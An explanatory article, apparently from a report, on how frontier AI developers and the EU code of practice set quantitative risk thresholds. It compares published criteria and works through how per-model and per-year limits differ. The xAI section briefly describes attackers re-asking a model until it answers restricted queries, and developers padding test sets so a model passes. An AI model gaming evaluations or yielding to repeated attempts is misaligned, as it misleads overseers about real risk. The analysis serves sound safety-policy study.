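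Whether the regulator's limit is stricter than the developer's depends on how many people are injured for each death, because the regulator counts only deaths and the developer also counts serious injuries. If there are no serious injuries, 1,000 deaths means 1,000 casualties. A line with a slope of −1 through the developer's two limits allows 1 in 20,000 at that size, so the regulator's limit is 2.5 times as strict. If there are three serious injuries for each death, 1,000 deaths means 4,000 casualties. The developer's line then allows only 1 in 80,000, so the regulator's limit is more lenient.

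### Ten questions for checking a threshold

These questions work for a threshold that somebody else wrote, and for one's own.

1. What event counts as harm? If two readers can disagree about whether a given event qualifies, the text probably relies on a word such as "severe" without a number.
2. How likely may that event be? If no estimate, however high, would clearly break the limit, the text has no usable probability.
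3. What is the exposure unit? Something is wrong if the developer can meet the limit by renaming a version or splitting a release.
4. What period does the limit cover, and when does later harm count? Be suspicious if the estimate falls because the developer promises to retire the model sooner, or if a weapons project that takes three years never appears in any year's figure.
5. What is the baseline? A moving baseline shows itself when the measured risk falls after a competitor releases a more dangerous model.
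6. Does the limit cover the chance of harm, or the chance that an attempt succeeds? If making the model free would double the number of attempts without changing the result, the limit covers only the chance per attempt.
7. Which figure from the range has to pass? Watch for a single number without a range, or a switch from mean to median after the estimate comes in.
8. Which domains does the limit cover, and who adds them up? The usual sign of trouble is that every team reports a pass and nobody can give the total.
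9. How does the limit allow for other developers? If it would be the same with five companies or fifty, it doesn't control the total.
10. What happens if the estimate exceeds the limit, and can an outsider check? The worst sign is a limit that rises shortly after a model exceeds it.

One way to use the list is to invent an estimate with a number for every part, then give it and the threshold to two people who haven't discussed them. If one passes the model and the other fails it, comparing their answers to the ten questions will show which part of the wording is unclear.

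### Four published criteria

Companies rarely write thresholds as complete as the invented one. Four published examples have different gaps. The first two come from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The third, from xAI's 2025 framework, is an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted queries. The fourth comes from the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which has criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

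The table covers only the criteria themselves, so "missing" means that the criterion doesn't contain that part.

| Part | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | xAI | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Severe scale" | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Missing | Four named risks |
| Likelihood | "Acceptable level" | "Sufficiently minimize" | 1 in 20 | Left to the developer |
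| Exposure unit | New or materially changed model | New or changed deployment | Test query | Model |
| Period | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Baseline | No generative AI, then other public models | Tools of 2021 for biology, then other companies' models | Missing | Left to the developer |
| Condition | Chance of harm | Chance of harm | Someone asks | Left to the developer |
| Estimate | Missing | Missing | Measured rate | Left to the developer |
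| All domains together | Missing | Missing | Missing | Overall risk must be acceptable |

### Google DeepMind's "additional expected harm"

Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber misuse is a level of ability that gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A note defines the baseline as a world without generative AI. The equivalent threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also specifies attackers with low to medium resources.

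The phrase could mean that the added expected harm, summed over all attacks, is severe. The USD 67.9 billion a year that Anterola and colleagues calculated for cybercrime might then qualify, although most of it comes from small frauds. Or the phrase could cover only the harm from attacks that are each severe. In the same calculation, attacks that cost more than USD 1 billion on average add only about USD 10 million a year. The words "high impact" suggest this narrower meaning, but stating a minimum harm per attack would make the phrase clearer.

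The baseline also changes during the process. To decide whether a model has reached the threshold, the company compares it with a world without generative AI. The company may then consider whether other public models are equally capable and less protected when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The new model in the earlier baseline example could therefore reach the threshold because it adds 1.0 point compared with a world without modern AI, and the company could then accept the risk because the model adds only 0.1 compared with a competitor's model.

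Google DeepMind's rule for updates is better because the company compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, which may be several updates old. Small gains over several updates can therefore add up and justify a new assessment. The weakness is that the company decides whether a gain is meaningful and whether it could undermine the case for accepting the risk.

Google DeepMind acknowledges in the framework that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

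### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI has the clearest definition of harm among the four. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is 40 times the 50 casualties in the Californian and New York laws. But the definition is unclear about whether the harm must come from one event. At USD 67.9 billion a year, cybercrime added by AI wouldn't reach "hundreds of billions" in any single year, but three years of it would total about USD 204 billion. OpenAI tracks a danger only if its harms are immediate or impossible to remedy, which suggests it means single events.

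OpenAI's baseline depends on the type of risk. For biological and chemical weapons, its "High" threshold measures the model's help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the comparison is with OpenAI's researchers in 2024. The "High" threshold for cyber risk doesn't specify a baseline. When OpenAI's safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk from other companies' models, so OpenAI has the same problem of a changing baseline as Google DeepMind.

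Renaming a version wouldn't exempt it from OpenAI's rules, which apply to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold without adequate safeguards already in place. The rules also cover changes in how people can use an existing model. Letting an unchanged model operate users' computers, as the invented developer did, would probably have counted as a significant new feature and required a new assessment.

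The biggest gap is still that OpenAI states no probability. It only requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an internal group advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards do so.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced plans to rewrite this framework because the rules no longer fit its systems, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the Astra model had reached that level for cyber risk, and linked to the 2025 version. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November don't include a new version.

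### xAI's answer rate and the EU code

xAI's criterion has an exact number, which makes it look the most precise of the four. But it limits how often a model answers forbidden questions, and this is several steps away from harm. An attacker can also ask again, and 20 independent attempts at a 5% answer rate would give a 64% chance of at least one answer.

The result also depends on the test requests. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 disguised requests, a rate of 20%. If the developer adds 400 blunt requests that the model always refuses, the rate falls to 4% and the model passes. To prevent this, a developer could finalize the requests before testing, set a separate limit for the hardest ones, and estimate how much an attacker gains from each answer.

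It is also unclear what happens if a model fails. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision.

The EU code differs from the other three because it requires developers to write their own criteria. They must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of model capabilities, and explain how they use the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. The requirement to consider overall risk is an advantage over the three companies' criteria. But a company can satisfy the code without stating a probability of harm, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different risks.

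### What outside assessments found

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. They attribute these low scores to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that the frameworks use without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

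They also calculated that an imaginary company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a limit. Companies could therefore improve their governance a lot by copying each other, but they have few good examples to follow for risk limits. Capability thresholds are much more common. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which found them in 9 of 12 published policies.

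Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for an explicit limit. Without one, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can hardly question that level of risk. An explicit limit also makes it obvious when a company weakens its standards.

The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring involved judgement. SaferAI also scored the companies against its own proposed framework, which requires a numeric tolerance where possible, so a low score for not having one is partly a result of SaferAI's choice of criteria.

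The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent and covers evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies. Their grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The index reports that the frameworks of the five leading Western companies "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make their thresholds measurable.

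This agreement is weaker evidence than two separate studies would normally provide. The index grades frameworks under the same four headings that SaferAI uses, so the reviewers were looking for similar things. One reviewer, Stuart Russell, has himself proposed a numeric limit. Still, the descriptions of missing numbers are easy to check, and the Google DeepMind and OpenAI criteria above match them.

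### Comparing 0.1% per model with 1 in 10,000 per year

Suppose that one company limits its risk to 0.1% per model and another to 1 in 10,000 per year. The yearly limit is a number ten times smaller, but that doesn't make it ten times as strict. Before calling either limit stricter, a reviewer needs to know or assume ten things:

1. Both limits cover the same harm.
2. They use the same baseline.
3. They use the same condition, so that one doesn't assume an attempt while the other counts how many people try.
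4. They apply to the same figure, such as the mean.
5. They cover the same domains and add them up in the same way.
6. The yearly limit applies to each model, to a developer or to the whole industry.
7. Developers release a certain number of models per year.
8. Each model stays in use for a certain time, including any downloaded copies.
9. The risk follows a certain pattern over that time.
10. The models' failures are linked to a certain degree.

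The table assumes that the first five conditions hold, that the 0.1% covers all the risk from a model's use, and that each model's risk is constant while people use it.

| Yearly limit applies to | Situation | Allowed by 0.1% per model | Allowed by 1 in 10,000 per year | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model | 2 years of use | 0.1% in total | 0.02% in total | Yearly, 5 times |
| Each model | 10 years of use | 0.1% in total | 0.1% in total | Equal |
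| Each model | 30 years of use | 0.1% in total | 0.3% in total | Per model, 3 times |
| One developer | 4 new models a year, independent | 0.4% a year | 0.01% a year | Yearly, 40 times |
| One developer | 4 new models a year that all fail together | 0.1% a year | 0.01% a year | Yearly, 10 times |
| Whole industry | 20 new models a year, independent | 2% a year | 0.01% a year | Yearly, 200 times |

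If the yearly limit applies to a developer that releases models at a steady pace, the length of use no longer matters, because longer use lowers each model's yearly risk but raises the number of models in use at once by the same factor. The two limits are then equal if the developer releases one model every ten years.

The comparison changes again when risk is spread unevenly over the years. A model used for ten years, with all of its 0.1% risk in the third year, meets the per-model limit but exceeds the yearly limit tenfold that year.

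The first five conditions can reverse the result. Suppose a developer releases one model a year. If both limits cover the same harm, the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 is ten times as strict as the 0.1% limit per model. But suppose the limit per model covers incidents with more than 50 casualties, while the yearly limit covers only those with more than 1,000. On a line with a slope of −1, 1 in 10,000 at 1,000 casualties corresponds to 0.2% at 50, so the limit per model is twice as strict.

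Which limit is stricter can also depend on whether each applies to the median or the mean. If the yearly limit applies to the median and the per-model limit to the mean, an estimate whose mean is 50 times its median could meet the yearly limit with a mean of 0.5%. That mean is five times what the per-model limit allows.

Anterola and colleagues suggest converting thresholds into one unit, the added expected harm per year. This helps when thresholds cover different kinds of attack, but converting an exceedance limit requires knowing the average size of the incidents it covers. Suppose the per-model limit covers incidents above 50 casualties, which average 200, and the yearly limit covers incidents above 1,000, which average 10,000. With one model a year, the per-model limit then allows 0.2 expected casualties a year and the yearly limit allows 1, so the yearly limit is five times as lenient.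 If the larger incidents average only 2,000 casualties, the two limits allow the same expected harm.
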